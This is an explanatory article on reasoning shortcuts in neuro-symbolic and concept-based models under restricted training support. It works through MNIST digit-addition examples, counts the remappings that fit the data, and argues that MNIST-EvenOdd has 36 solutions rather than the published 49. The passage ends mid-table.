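# Restricted concept support in benchmarks: training on some concept combinations and testing on the rest

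## Concepts, labels and what training does not supervise

In a benchmark with restricted concept support, a model trains on only some combinations of concepts and is tested on the others. Concepts are human-readable facts about an input, such as the value of a handwritten digit or the presence of a pedestrian in a street photograph. A concept combination gives a value to every concept of an input, so a picture of a 4 beside a 6 has the combination (4, 6). Researchers use this design to find out whether a model that gives the right answers has also learned the concepts behind them. A model can give right answers without learning the concepts because of how such models work and what their training data leave out.

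### Two steps from image to label

The models predict in two steps. First, a concept extractor, in practice a neural network, maps the input to a probability for each possible concept value. Then an inference layer maps concept values to the label, which is the output the user wants.

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard example, MNIST addition. MNIST is a widely used collection of images of single handwritten digits. Each input is a pair of these images and the label is the sum of the two digits, so an image of a 3 with an image of a 5 has the label 8. The concepts are the two digit values. There are 100 concept combinations but only 19 labels, from 0 to 18, so most labels belong to several combinations.

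An ordinary neural network can learn to map the two images directly to one of the 19 sums. In DeepProbLog, a programming language that combines neural networks with probabilistic logic, the programmer instead writes a single clause stating that the label is the sum of the two digits, and a neural network only has to recognize the digits. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), an extended account of the system, reports that this version learned faster than the direct network and ended up more accurate. It attributes this to the direct network having to handle 100 combinations of digits, while the digit network has to distinguish only ten values. Manhaeve and colleagues also noted that the trained digit network can be reused in any other task that involves digits, and that the addition program extends to numbers of several digits with no new training. Such reuse depends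 on the network outputting "4" for images of a 4.

DeepProbLog is a neuro-symbolic predictor. The designers of such predictors supply the inference layer as knowledge, a rule that ties concepts to labels, and training adjusts only the concept extractor. Concept bottleneck models also extract concepts and infer the label from them, but they learn both steps. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write such a model as f(g(x)), where g maps the input x to concepts and f maps those concepts to the label. In one application, g predicts ten clinical variables from a knee x-ray, including bone spurs and joint-space narrowing, and f uses them to grade arthritis. In another, g predicts 112 attributes of a bird in a photograph and f picks one of 200 species. A radiologist who disagrees with the model about a bone spur can correct that one value, and f then recomputes the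 grade.

The two families also differ in what their training data contain, which matters more here than their architecture. The original concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues train on inputs annotated with both a label and concepts, such as whether an x-ray shows a bone spur, but they have to learn the rule that maps concepts to labels. DeepProbLog is given the rule but trains without digit labels. This contrast is less clear in later work. Concept annotations are expensive, as Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) note in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, and some newer concept-based models take them from other AI models or do without them. If a model is given neither the rule nor the concepts, it can learn both incorrectly, a failure that the same paper calls a joint reasoning shortcut.

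### What the label probability measures

DeepProbLog computes the probability of a label by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to it. For an input x, a label y, concept combinations c and knowledge K:

$$p(y \mid x; K) = \sum_{c} p(y \mid c; K)\, p(c \mid x)$$

The factor p(c | x) comes from the neural network. The factor p(y | c; K) comes from the rule, and in the addition task it is simply 1 if the two digits in c sum to y and 0 if they do not. If the network processes each image separately, p(c | x) is the product of two digit probabilities, and the formula becomes

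$$p(y \mid x_1, x_2) = \sum_{c_1 + c_2 = y} p(c_1 \mid x_1)\, p(c_2 \mid x_2)$$

Suppose a pair of images has the label 5. The sum includes six combinations: (0, 5), (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2), (4, 1) and (5, 0). If the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to the value 2 for the first image and 0.8 to the value 3 for the second, the combination (2, 3) contributes 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Each of the other five combinations contributes the product of its own two probabilities. Training adjusts the network to increase the logarithm of this sum, averaged over all training examples.

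The digit network is trained only through the effect of its outputs on the probability of the sum, without labels that identify an individual image as, for example, a 2. Manhaeve and colleagues describe the digit classifier's output as a latent representation, meaning a quantity inside the model that the data do not record. They reasonably present this as an advantage, because anyone who can add up two numbers on a form can produce training labels without annotating each digit. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of the field, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) describe label-only training as the usual practice for neuro-symbolic predictors, again because annotating every concept costs too much.

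Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) proved in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* that the training objective reaches its maximum exactly when, for every training example, the network puts all of its probability on combinations that the rule allows for that example's label. The true combination is always among these, but the objective does not favor it over the others.

This is easy to overlook because the program contains names. The programmer who writes the clause for addition calls one output of the network "two" and another "three". In ordinary logic programming, a symbol means what the programmer uses it to mean, but in a trained predictor the names are only positions in an output vector. The training sums link the position called "two" to pictures of a 2, and the question is how tightly they constrain that link.

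### One sum, several readings

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the training data establish only that an image of a 2 followed by an image of a 3 has the label 5, the sum of the digits. The intended reading is (2, 3), but (0, 5), (1, 4) and the three reversed pairs fit the label equally well. A network that assigns probability 1 to a 0 in the first image and a 5 in the second also assigns probability 1 to the label 5, as the correct network does, so the two have the same loss.

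When a network processes the two images separately, training discourages it from splitting its probability between the candidates. Suppose it gives 2 and 1 a probability of 0.5 each for the first image, and does the same with 3 and 4 for the second. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 0.25, but two of them, (2, 4) and (1, 3), have the wrong sum, so the label 5 gets only 0.5. In this case training pushes the network towards a definite reading, but not towards the right one in particular.

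The ambiguity varies with the label. A sum of 0 allows only the pair (0, 0), while *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that a sum of 10 allows nine pairs. More data of the same kind does not reduce the ambiguity. Ten thousand more images of 2s and 3s in different handwriting, always in that order and with the label 5, would still allow the same six pairs.

New combinations do help, because a digit that occurs in two different pairs must have one value that fits both sums. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, by Marconato, Teso and Passerini, gives a small example with two training facts, one pair that sums to 1 and another that sums to 2. If these are read as 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2, only two solutions remain. One is correct, and the other assigns the value 1 to images of a 0, 0 to images of a 1, and 1 to images of a 2. The sums then become 1 + 0 and 1 + 1,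 so the predicted labels are still correct even though images of 0 and 2 have the same value.

The original MNIST addition task does not restrict the combinations, as its training data contain all 100. According to *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), no wrong solution is possible in this task as long as the model processes the two images separately, because the sum of a digit with itself determines the digit's value. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) therefore uses the full task as a shortcut-free reference point.

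The support of a training set is the set of concept combinations that occur in it with non-zero probability, regardless of how many images there are of each. A training set has restricted support if it covers only some of the possible combinations. Authors also use the term "biased version" of a task and, occasionally, "support bias".

A concept remapping is the function from the true concept values to the values that a model assigns to them, for instance "2 becomes 0 and 3 becomes 5". For a model that has learned the intended concepts, this function is the identity. A reasoning shortcut is any other remapping that still yields the right label on every combination in the support. In machine learning, "shortcut" also has an older use, for models that exploit an accidental correlation between inputs and labels, such as a watermark that accompanies one class. A reasoning shortcut does not require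 such a correlation, and it can arise even with a correct rule and noiseless labels, however much data is collected.

An out-of-distribution split, or OOD split, is test data made of combinations that did not occur in training, or data to which a different rule applies. With the remapping above, a pair of 2s would come out as 0 + 0 = 0 when the right answer is 4, and the shortcut would be in the open. (An unseen pair does not always have this effect: 3 followed by 2 still gives 5.)

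Reasoning shortcuts can come from restricted support or from the rule itself, because some rules leave concepts ambiguous even when every combination occurs in training. In an example from Bortolotti and colleagues, the label records whether two bits differ, so a model that swaps 0 and 1 throughout still classifies every input correctly. In digit addition, training on every combination does determine the concepts, which makes the task convenient for studying the effect of missing combinations.

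### Why wrong concepts matter when the labels are right

The usual example is a driving model that detects pedestrians and red lights in dashboard camera images and applies the rule that the car must stop if either is present. A model that reports a red light whenever a pedestrian appears will still stop every time it should, but its explanations will be false, because they will attribute a stop for a pedestrian to a traffic light that is not there. Formal checks written in terms of concepts fail as well. If an engineer proves that the vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian, the proof applies to whatever the output called "pedestrian" actually tracks. The concepts can also fail when they are reused for a different task. Marconato and colleagues imagine the same concept extractor in an autonomous ambulance, under a new rule that permits crossing a red light in an emergency. The ambulance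 would then drive on with people in the road, because the extractor mistakes them for red lights.

The ambulance is a thought experiment, and the overview limits the concern it raises. A reasoning shortcut does no harm if a model is needed only for accurate labels on data like its training data, under the same rule. In systems such as DeepProbLog, the output even remains consistent with the rule, because the inference layer enforces consistency whatever the concepts mean. Shortcuts become a problem when the concepts themselves are put to any use, and those uses are a large part of the case for building models in two steps.

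Label accuracy on familiar combinations cannot detect the problem, so a test has to include combinations left out of training. This restricted-support design goes back to the 2023 work on continual learning, in which a model must learn a sequence of tasks without losing the ability to do the earlier ones. Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues built MNAdd-Shortcut for that work, a version of digit addition whose first task contains only four pairs of even digits and whose second contains only odd digits. They added a separate test set of combinations found in neither task, such as an odd digit with an even one. Bortolotti and colleagues later included an even-and-odd variant in their benchmark suite as MNAdd-EvenOdd.

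## Why fewer observed combinations admit more wrong solutions

Each combination in the training data imposes one condition on the concepts that a model can learn, so when the data contains fewer combinations, more wrong concepts can fit it. The number of additional wrong concepts depends on the rule and on how the model processes its input, and in many tasks one can calculate it before training.

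### What a perfect fit requires

The argument starts from the likelihood theorem in the 2023 continual-learning paper by Marconato and colleagues. K is the rule, and K[Y/y] is the same rule with the label set to y. In digit addition, for example, K[Y/2] is the equation c₁ + c₂ = 2. The theorem is that a model attains the maximum likelihood if and only if, for every training example (x, y), every combination with nonzero probability under p(C | x) satisfies K[Y/y].

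When each combination has exactly one label, the probability of the correct label is the sum of the probabilities of the combinations that lead to it. This sum is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if combinations that lead to other labels have zero probability. The intended concepts reach 1 on every example, so any other model with the same likelihood must do so too.

Marconato and colleagues illustrate the condition with a training set of four pairs of digits: 0 + 6 = 6, 2 + 8 = 10, 4 + 6 = 10 and 4 + 8 = 12. A model fits this set perfectly if the two values it assigns to each pair add up to the correct sum.

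### Concept remappings and the count

Two networks can differ in millions of weights and still read every image in the same way. It is therefore easier to study what a network does to concept values than to study the network itself. Let g be the true concept combination of an input and c the predicted one. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues define the concept remapping of an extractor f as its average output over all inputs that show g:

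$$\alpha_f(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid g)}\,[f(x)]$$

The result is a probability distribution over combinations. If it puts all its probability on a single combination for every g, the remapping is deterministic and can be written as a function, c = α(g). For example, a network that always classifies a 2 followed by a 3 as a 0 followed by a 5 has α(2, 3) = (0, 5).

Now let β(c) be the label that the rule gives to the combination c, and supp(G) the support. A deterministic remapping fits the training data if

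$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathrm{supp}(G)$$

The identity always meets this condition, and any other remapping that meets it is a reasoning shortcut. The definition also covers a model that reads all its training combinations correctly but misreads a new one, because its remapping differs from the identity only outside the support.

The condition has one requirement for each training combination. A remapping that meets all of these requirements also meets any subset of them, so removing a combination from training can enlarge the set of fitting remappings but cannot shrink it.

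The XOR rule on two bits gives the label 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. A model could read each of the four combinations as any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 functions from combinations to combinations. When all four are in the training data, each has two readings that give the right label. The overview therefore gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 fitting functions, 15 of which are shortcuts. If (1, 1) is missing from training, the model can read it as any of the four combinations, and the number of fitting functions rises to 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32.

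Suppose instead that the same network reads each bit separately. To fit the training pair (0, 1), it must map 0 and 1 to different values, so it can only learn the identity or the function that swaps 0 and 1. Both also give the right label for (1, 1), so removing that pair from training doesn't change the set of possible solutions.

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* gives the general formula for the number of deterministic solutions:

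$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \bigwedge_{g \in \mathrm{supp}(G)} \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \Big\}$$

Here 𝒜 is the set of deterministic remappings that the architecture can produce, the large wedge means "and", and the term in braces contributes 1 if a remapping fits every training combination and 0 otherwise. The sum includes the identity, so a total of 1 means there are no deterministic shortcuts. The later overview subtracts 1 to count only the shortcuts.

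### Reading the digits together or separately

In digit addition, the set 𝒜 matters a great deal. An extractor that receives both images can let its reading of one digit depend on the other. For example, it can read a 4 as a 1 when the other digit is a 6, and as a 9 when the other digit is an 8. In principle, it can map each of the 100 digit combinations to any of the 100, which gives 100¹⁰⁰ possible functions.

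The training pairs 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8 have 7, 9, 9 and 7 possible readings, because seven pairs of digits sum to 6, nine to 10 and seven to 12. A joint extractor can choose a reading for each training pair independently, so 7 × 9 × 9 × 7 = 3,969 assignments fit the labels, and only one of them is correct. The labels do not constrain the other 96 combinations at all, so the extractor could read even 6 + 4, a training pair in reverse order, as (0, 0).

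Training on every combination would reduce this freedom but not remove it. If M combinations share a label, a joint extractor can map each of them to any of the M, which gives M^M possible mappings. Multiplying these counts over all 19 sums gives about 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ functions that fit the data. Training on only the four pairs leaves 3,969 × 100⁹⁶ such functions, or roughly 4 × 10¹⁹⁵.

An extractor that applies the same network to each image has far fewer options, because one function from ten digit values to ten digit values determines its output for every combination. There are 10¹⁰ such functions. More importantly, the 4, the 6 and the 8 each occur in two training pairs, so each must now be assigned a single value that fits both sums. Only a handful of these functions fit the same four pairs.

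*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* calls an extractor disentangled if each predicted concept depends only on the corresponding true concept. In an experiment on this property, with every combination in the training data, the researchers compared DeepProbLog with two other neuro-symbolic predictors: the Semantic Loss, which penalizes a network for concepts and labels that violate the rule, and Logic Tensor Networks, which express the rule in fuzzy logic. They trained models of each type until they had 30 with a likelihood of at least 0.95, then counted how many had learned a shortcut.

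Joint extractors learned wrong solutions in most runs, even on complete data. On digit addition, 96.7 percent of the DeepProbLog models learned one, as did 82.9 percent of the Semantic Loss models and all of the Logic Tensor Networks. On the parity of three bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, every model of all three types did. When the researchers enforced disentanglement, no model of any type learned a wrong solution on either task.

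This remedy requires an input that can be split into a separate part for each concept. Two digits side by side are easy to separate, but a dashcam image is not divided into one region for pedestrians and another for traffic lights. Disentanglement also does not make up for missing combinations, since the handful of solutions for the four pairs above remains even when the model reads the digits separately.

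### What the count takes for granted

The formula assumes that the input determines the concepts and that the rule is deterministic, meaning that each combination of concepts has exactly one label. The 2023 paper formalizes the first assumption with an invertible function that produces each input from its true concepts and its style, such as the handwriting, so the concepts can always be recovered.

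Comparing a remapping with the identity is a valid test only if the concepts can be recovered from the images. Suppose some handwritten digits could be either a 4 or a 9. A good extractor would give both values some probability for these images. Its average output over all images of a 4 would include some probability for 9, so even the intended remapping would differ from the identity.

A failure of determinism is harder to notice. Suppose the only driving rule is that a car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. On a clear road, this rule permits both "stop" and "go", and DeepProbLog divides the probability equally between them. Suppose also that drivers in the training data stop on a clear road three times out of four. A model that correctly predicts a clear road gives "stop" a probability of 0.5, while one that predicts a pedestrian gives it a probability of 1. The model that fits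 the data best puts half its probability on a clear road and half on a pedestrian who is not there, which gives "stop" a probability of exactly 0.75.

No deterministic remapping fits these data as well as the solution that training favors, so the formula would miss that solution. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* proves more generally that, with a non-deterministic rule, some optimal solutions may not be mixtures of deterministic ones, and these may even be the only optimal solutions.

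When both assumptions hold, every optimal solution for a model based on probabilistic logic, such as DeepProbLog, is a mixture of the deterministic solutions. Two deterministic solutions can be mixed in infinitely many proportions, although a network that treats the two digits as independent cannot express all of the mixtures.

If the identity is the only deterministic solution, there are no wrong deterministic solutions to mix with it. The overview extends this guarantee to other inference layers, provided that a model never gains by spreading its probability over different labels. Addition in DeepProbLog meets this requirement. A model that assigns all its probability to (0, 1) gives the sum 1 a probability of 1, whereas one that divides its probability equally between (0, 1) and (0, 2) gives the sums 1 and 2 only 0.5 each. To rule out all shortcuts, it is therefore enough to rule out the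 deterministic ones.

A large count shows that the labels permit many wrong solutions, but not how often training leads to one. That also depends on the network, its starting weights and the optimizer, which the formula doesn't include.

### Counting shortcuts before training

Because the formula involves no images or trained weights, a benchmark designer can evaluate it in advance. But the number of remappings grows exponentially, so trying every one soon becomes impractical. Bortolotti and colleagues' benchmark suite, rsbench, includes countrss, a program that translates the problem into logic and uses existing solvers to do the counting.

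The program represents concepts as strings of zeros and ones, with one position for each possible value of each concept, and a remapping as a matrix A of zeros and ones such that c = Ag. Each training combination g requires Ag to lead to the same label as g. Together these requirements form one logical formula whose unknowns are the entries of A, and each assignment of values that satisfies it is a remapping that fits the training data. Counting these assignments is a standard problem called model counting, because logicians call a satisfying assignment a "model". The program can count exactly or, for more complex tasks, approximately.

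Bortolotti and colleagues exclude one task in the suite, the dashcam dataset BDD-OIA, because countrss needs the two assumptions above. The later overview treats both assumptions as satisfied for BDD-OIA, though its worked examples use a simplified version with three concepts.

Bortolotti and colleagues used two rules on three bits to show how the amount of training data affects the number of solutions. AND gives the label 1 only if all three bits are 1, and XOR gives their parity. With all eight combinations in the training data, countrss finds 6 solutions for AND and 24 for XOR. With a single training example, it finds 192 for XOR. For AND, it finds 48 if the example has the label 1 and 336 if it has the label 0.

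These figures cannot refer to an extractor that can read the three bits jointly. For AND, seven combinations share the label 0, so such an extractor would have 7⁷ = 823,543 fitting remappings on complete data. For XOR it would have only 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536, so AND would be the more ambiguous rule.

All five figures match a narrower set of remappings, in which each predicted bit depends on a different true bit, in any order. Three bits have six possible orders, and each bit has four possible functions from {0, 1} to {0, 1}: keep the value, swap it, always output 0, or always output 1. This gives 6 × 4³ = 384 remappings before considering any training data.

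| Rule | Training data | Choices of bit functions that fit, out of 64 | Times six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | all eight combinations | 1 | 6 |
| XOR | all eight combinations | 4 | 24 |
| AND | one example with label 1 | 8 | 48 |
| AND | one example with label 0 | 56 | 336 |
| XOR | one example | 32 | 192 |

With complete data, every bit must keep its value under AND, so only the order of the bits can change. Under XOR, 0 and 1 can also be swapped in any two of the three bits, which gives four choices, including no swap. A single AND example with the label 1 requires the function for each bit to map 1 to 1 but lets it map 0 to either value, so there are 2³ = 8 choices. An example with the label 0 rules out only the eight choices that map all three of its bits to 1.

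If this is what countrss counts, its totals include the intended solution, and the 6 for AND are the correct reading and five reorderings. This agrees with the paper's criterion that a count above 1 indicates shortcuts. An architecture that ties each predicted bit to a fixed image would remove the reorderings. The table also shows that a single positive AND example eliminates 336 of the 384 remappings, while a single negative one eliminates only 48.

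In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat the same problem as a constraint satisfaction problem, like Sudoku. The unknowns are the values that a network assigns to each kind of image, and each training combination gives an equation between them. Each kind of image has the same value wherever it occurs, which corresponds to a single network that reads the images separately. They use answer set programming, a form of logic programming whose solvers can list every solution.

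In their introductory example, four kinds of images show the digits 0 to 3, and the training data establish only that 0 and 3 add up to 3 and that 1 and 2 add up to 3. If every digit must have a different value, eight assignments satisfy both equations. One of them swaps 1 and 2, another swaps 0 and 3. Telling the model the value of the 1 leaves two of the eight. (The paper gives four, which is the correct number if digits may share a value.)

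Takemura and colleagues trace the ambiguity to the structure of the equations. If we connect any two digits that occur in the same equation, the example splits into two groups, {0, 3} and {1, 2}, and the values in one group can change independently of those in the other. A restricted support can easily produce such groups. For example, if a training set pairs even digits only with even ones and odd digits only with odd ones, no equation links an even digit to an odd one.

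A task can still have shortcuts even when all the digits are connected. Suppose three values a, b and c, each between 0 and 2, have to satisfy two conditions: b is one more than a, and c is one more than b, with 0 following 2. The solutions are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Swapping two values never turns one solution into another, so a check for swaps alone would miss the shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues prove that passing such a check is necessary but not sufficient for a task to have no shortcuts.

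Their default setting considers only assignments in which all values differ, which can hide shortcuts. Their version of the MNIST-Half task has the digits 0 to 4 and the training pairs 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. If all values must differ, the intended assignment is the only solution. If digits may share a value, a network can also read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. The algorithm can also search without the restriction, which is safer for trained networks because the label likelihood does not penalize a network for giving two digits the same value.

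Proving that a task has no shortcuts means ruling out every alternative assignment, whereas a single wrong assignment proves that it has them. Takemura and colleagues show that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the task. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which is generally considered harder still. This hardly matters for ten digits and a few dozen training pairs, but it does for rules with many interrelated concepts.

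### Ambiguous rules and missing combinations

Comparing the number of solutions that complete data permit with the number that the actual training set permits shows where the shortcuts come from. If complete data permit several solutions, as with two-bit XOR, the rule is ambiguous for that architecture, and collecting the missing combinations cannot remove the ambiguity. If complete data permit only the intended solution, as with addition of separately read digits, any shortcuts in the smaller training set are due to the missing combinations.

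The overview presents a quick test of the rule, from work by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth, for a single network that reads each part of the input separately. The test is whether different values give different labels when all positions have the same value. Addition passes because the pairs (0, 0), (1, 1), ..., (9, 9) have the sums 0, 2, ..., 18, which are all different. Two-bit XOR fails because (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have the label 0.

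Three-bit XOR passes this test, even though it is a standard example of a rule that remains ambiguous on complete data. If a shared network swaps 0 and 1, it does so in all three positions, which changes the parity. A network that reads the bits jointly can swap just two of them and keep the label. Whether a rule is ambiguous therefore depends on the architecture, which is why disentanglement could eliminate every shortcut in the parity experiment.

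For rules that pass, Wang and colleagues also derived a bound for imperfect models. With two digits, the share of misread digits is at most on the order of the square root of the share of wrong sums. Roughly speaking, if a network misreads one 4 in ten as a 7, it misreads both digits in only one in a hundred pairs of 4s. A model with a small error in the labels can therefore have a considerably larger error in the concepts.

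According to the overview, guarantees of this type rule out all shortcuts only if every combination occurs in training. Passing the test therefore doesn't rule out shortcuts when the support is restricted. However, the number of missing combinations is a poor predictor of the risk. The ten pairs of equal digits alone would determine every digit's value for a shared network, but the even-and-odd version of addition in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* has 16 training pairs and still permits shortcuts.

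Both causes can be present in one task. The continual-learning paper by Marconato and colleagues describes a model that must decide whether two objects have the same color. It first sees only gray and red objects, then only green and blue ones. If one network reads the color of each object separately, complete data would still permit 24 solutions, because the rule does not depend on which color has which name. With no pairs that mix the two groups, 12 × 12 = 144 solutions fit the data. The additional 120 give the same value to at least two colors. One of them reads green as gray and blue as red, so it is right on every training pair but treats a gray object and a green one as the same color.

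## Digit addition worked through: which training pairs fix the digits

Digit addition is simple enough to solve by hand, because every training pair is a linear equation in two unknown digit values. MNIST-EvenOdd, which rsbench calls MNAdd-EvenOdd, has eight of these equations:

$$
\begin{aligned}
0 + 6 &= 6 & \qquad 1 + 5 &= 6 \\
2 + 8 &= 10 & 3 + 7 &= 10 \\
4 + 6 &= 10 & 1 + 9 &= 10 \\
4 + 8 &= 12 & 3 + 9 &= 12
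\end{aligned}
$$

Each pair occurs in both orders, so the training set covers 16 of the 100 ordered combinations. The even half and the odd half happen to have the same four labels: 6, 10, 10 and 12.

The calculation assumes that one network reads each image separately and gives it a value from 0 to 9. The order of the images therefore makes no difference (6 + 0 gives the same equation as 0 + 6), and there are only eight equations.

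### Solving the two halves

Let α(d) be the value that the network gives to images of the digit d. The pair 0 + 6 then requires α(0) and α(6) to add up to 6, and each of the other three even pairs sets a condition of the same kind. In their continual-learning paper, Marconato and colleagues point out that the even half amounts to four equations in five unknowns, so it has infinitely many solutions in the real numbers. To find them, suppose that the network reads a 4 as 4 + s. The pair 4 + 6 then makes the 6 a 6 − s, and the pair 4 + 8 makes the 8 an 8 − s. If the 6 is too low by s, the 0 has to be too high by s for 0 + 6 to come out right, and in the same way the pair 2 + 8 raises the 2:

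$$\alpha(0) = s, \quad \alpha(2) = 2 + s, \quad \alpha(4) = 4 + s, \quad \alpha(6) = 6 - s, \quad \alpha(8) = 8 - s$$

A digit reader can output only the whole numbers from 0 to 9. Because α(0) = s, s must be one of these numbers, and it can't exceed 5 because α(4) = 4 + s. The other three digits set looser limits, so s can be any whole number from 0 to 5, which gives six solutions.

The odd digits work the same way. If the network reads a 1 as 1 + u, the equations raise its reading of 3 by u and lower its readings of 5, 7 and 9 by u. The reading of 9 can't go above 9, and the reading of 5 can't go below 0, so u must be between 0 and 5, which again gives six solutions.

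| Shift (s or u) | Values for 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | Values for 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 4, 6, 8 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6, 4, 6 | 3, 5, 3, 5, 7 |
| 3 | 3, 5, 7, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 2, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 4, 6, 8, 2, 4 | 5, 7, 1, 3, 5 |
| 5 | 5, 7, 9, 1, 3 | 6, 8, 0, 2, 4 |

With a shift of 3, the four training pairs of even digits become 3 + 3 = 6, 5 + 5 = 10, 7 + 3 = 10 and 7 + 5 = 12. All four labels are right, although the network misclassifies every digit and assigns 0 and 6 the same value.

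No training pair contains both an even and an odd digit, so any row for the even digits can go with any row for the odd ones. That makes 6 × 6 = 36 solutions. One is the intended reading and the other 35 are reasoning shortcuts.

Only one of these 35 shortcuts gives every digit its own value. It sets both shifts to 5, so the even digits take the five odd values and the odd digits take the five even ones. The continual-learning paper describes its even half, which reads 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, as a frequent outcome of training. The solver of Takemura and colleagues also finds 35 shortcuts if digits may share a value and 1 if they may not.

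Mixtures of these solutions do not fit the data. If a network processes the images separately and splits its probability between two values for one image, it always gives some probability to a wrong sum. Any image of a 0 can appear beside any image of a 6, so a perfect fit also requires the same value for all images of a 0. These 36 solutions are therefore the only ones.

### Where the published figure of 49 comes from

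The appendix of *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* gives a higher number, counting seven solutions for each half and 7 · 7 = 49 in all.

The appendix starts from the pair 2 + 8 and considers ten possible values for the 8. It rules out 0 and 1 because 4 + 8 = 12 would then require the 4 to be 12 or 11. It rules out one more value because of the pair 0 + 6. That value is 9, which would make the 4 a 3 and the 6 a 7, so the 0 would have to be −1. The seven values from 2 to 8 remain, and the appendix assumes by symmetry that the odd half also has seven solutions.

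The network cannot read an 8 as a 2 either, because the equation for 4 + 8 would then require it to read the 4 as a 10. This is the solution with s = 6, which would read the even digits as 6, 8, 10, 0 and 2. It satisfies all four equations, but a network with outputs from 0 to 9 cannot produce it. The same limit rules out a seventh solution for the odd half, u = −1, which would require reading the 9 as a 10. So the correct count is 49 for a network with eleven outputs, from 0 to 10, and 36 for one with ten.

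Later papers also introduce a smaller discrepancy. The appendix calls the 49 solutions deterministic optima, which include the intended reading. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) and *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) both give 49 as the number of shortcuts. Even if each half had seven solutions, excluding the intended reading would leave 48 shortcuts.

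This does not appear to undermine the experiments in those papers, which need the task to have shortcuts, and it has many. The BEARS method trains several networks that should disagree about ambiguous concepts, and its designers considered the number of shortcuts when choosing how many networks to train. They used five for MNIST-EvenOdd and twenty for the driving dataset BDD-OIA, for which they count vastly more shortcuts. Whether the count for MNIST-EvenOdd is 35 or 49 hardly matters for that choice. It does matter to anyone checking a counting program against the published figure, because a correct program will appear to have missed some solutions.

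### Digits as points, pairs as lines

The algebra for the two halves generalizes to any set of training pairs. If we draw each digit as a point and each training pair as a line between its two digits, the even half of MNIST-EvenOdd becomes the path 0–6–4–8–2 and the odd half becomes 5–1–9–3–7.

If the network reads the digit d as d + s and training pairs d with e, it must read e as e − s to keep the sum correct. The shift therefore changes sign along every line, and the shift of one digit determines the shifts of all the others in its connected group. This leaves at most one shift per group that can be chosen freely, and the cycles in the drawing determine whether there is one.

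The three pairs 0 + 2, 2 + 4 and 4 + 0 form a triangle. If the 0 goes up by s, the 2 must go down by s and the 4 must go up by s. But the pair 4 + 0 then requires the 0 to go down by s, which is only possible if s = 0. The triangle therefore fixes all three digits and every other digit connected to them. Any cycle with an odd number of lines does the same. In a cycle with an even number of lines, the shift returns to the starting digit with its sign unchanged, so the cycle adds no information.

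A doubled digit such as 4 + 4 is a line from a point to itself, or a cycle of length one. Its equation is α(4) + α(4) = 8, so α(4) = 4. The complete addition task includes every doubled digit, so it has no shortcuts for a network that reads the digits separately.

A connected group without an odd cycle always splits into two sides, with every line running from one side to the other. One side can go up by s while the other goes down by s. Write R for the digits that go up when s is positive and L for those that go down. With values from 0 to 9, the number of possible shifts is

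$$1 + \min(9 - \max R,\ \min L) + \min(\min R,\ 9 - \max L)$$

The first minimum is the number of positive shifts that fit into the range, the second is the number of negative ones, and the 1 stands for the intended reading. For the even half, R is {0, 2, 4} and L is {6, 8}, so the formula gives 1 + min(5, 6) + min(0, 1) = 6. For the odd half, R is {1, 3} and L is {5, 7, 9}, so it gives 1 + min(6, 5) + min(1, 0) = 6.

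If 0 and 9 are on the same side, both minimums in the formula are zero, because a 9 cannot go up and a 0 cannot go down. For example, suppose a training set contains 0 + 5 and 9 + 5. The labels, 5 and 14, differ by 9, and 0 and 9 are the only digit values that far apart. So these two pairs fix all three digits without a cycle.

For sums of two digits, a connected group has no shortcut exactly when it contains an odd cycle or has 0 and 9 on the same side. Takemura and colleagues leave the corresponding question open for constraints in general. Their drawing of a task connects digits that occur in the same equation but leaves out lines from a digit to itself, so it would not show the effect of 4 + 4. Leaving them out is reasonable for a method that has to handle many types of rules, but for addition those lines are often the most informative.

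### What one more pair would change

Ignoring order, there are 55 pairs of digits, counting the doubled ones. MNIST-EvenOdd uses eight of them. Adding any one of the other 47 to the training set has one of four effects on the 36 solutions:

| Added pair | Example | Number of such pairs | Solutions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One even and one odd digit, both on the raised side or both on the lowered side | 0 + 1 | 12 | 1 |
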